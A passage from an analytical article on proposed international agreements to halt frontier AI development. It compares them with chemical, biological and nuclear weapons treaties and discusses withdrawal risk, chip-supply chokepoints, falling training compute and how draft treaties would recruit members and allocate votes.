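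The departures did not lead to widespread withdrawal. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined between March 2025 and May 2026, and the treaty still has 162 members. But withdrawal spread quickly among states facing the same threat. Three gave notice on one day, and two more did so within eight weeks. An AI agreement would have only a handful of members that mattered, all watching the same newcomer, so a similar cluster of departures could end it.

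Ukraine, which had the strongest reason to leave, began withdrawing in June 2025, but a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the fighting ends, so Ukraine is formally still a member. Finke notes a similar rule in the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Such a rule in an AI agreement would stop members from leaving during a war, but a government that feared war might leave before it began.

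### Where the comparison with chemical and biological weapons breaks down

Many countries have a chemical industry, and a laboratory for dangerous germs can be small. A treaty on chemical or biological weapons therefore needs many members to cover most of the places where someone could make one. Frontier AI depends on far fewer places. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and three companies in South Korea and the United States dominate the specialized memory that AI chips need. Belfield counts five places whose cooperation would be enough to control the chip supply: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

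Each of the controlled nuclear goods he considers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Controls on advanced AI chips would also affect fewer ordinary buyers than chemical controls do, because these chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips.

The supply of chips matters less once a model exists. An army uses up its nerve agent, and OPCW inspectors can verify the destruction of whatever is left. But once a model's weights have been on the internet, nobody can confirm that every copy has been destroyed. AI is closer to biological weapons in this respect, since living agents can also multiply from a small sample.

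Training a model to a given level of ability also takes less computation over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third every year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would then take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. Sixteen H100s, few enough to escape inspection, could train it in nine days instead of two years. The estimate covers a period when the world's richest companies were all working on the problem, so progress would probably be slower if members banned the research. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

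The remaining difference is that an AI agreement may need to recruit members faster. The Chemical Weapons Convention took about 12 years to recruit nearly every state, and its members could wait because nerve agents did not become much easier to make in the meantime. If an AI agreement took that long, its members might no longer be able to use chips to exert any control over the states still outside it.

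### A few members or nearly all

Scher and colleagues think a halt must eventually cover every country, because one superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, but they want to start with the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the others, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. An agreement between the two would therefore give them time to bring in other countries or cut off those countries' chip supply.

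Critics of this plan say that cautious states would slow down while reckless ones went ahead. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts this danger and lists three others: researchers might move to non-members, companies in member states might lose business to unregulated rivals, and small countries might stay out to avoid the cost of monitoring. The team would offer new members technical help and access to the coalition's computing power, and ban imports of AI services from countries that refuse to join.

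The chemical convention's trade rules are the closest test of such incentives. They probably attracted countries with little to give up, but they did not persuade Syria or North Korea to join. Most countries would also give up little by joining the coalition, because they have no prospect of building superintelligence. The coalition would most need a government that saw superintelligence as the way to overtake its rivals, but that government would be harder to win over with cheap computing.

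A small group of founders can also put off the states it hopes to recruit. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could amend the agreement for all members without a vote by the others. The council must approve short-notice inspections, and its decisions need the consent of both countries. Unless negotiators made an exception, either country could therefore block an inspection of itself, much as Russia can block a Security Council investigation. Belfield expects similar resentment of his proposal because it would divide the world into states that are allowed advanced chips and states that are not. He names the Emirates and Saudi Arabia as likely to object.

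A related draft gives other countries more say. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, sets the same ceilings on training. But every member would have a vote in a yearly conference, which would elect ten of the council's 15 members, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other five seats. A majority of the council could order an inspection, so no state would have a veto. This would be fairer to countries like India or Brazil, and it would make it possible to inspect the two leading AI powers. It would also make the treaty harder for those two powers to accept, and inspections would cover little if they didn't join.

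The choice is partly about timing. The United States, China and the chip suppliers have to join at the start, because any one of them could defeat the agreement from outside. The Emirates could join later if chip denial worked in the meantime. But the founders would have to offer latecomers a real share in decisions before training needed so little computing power that latecomers could do without the founders' chips.
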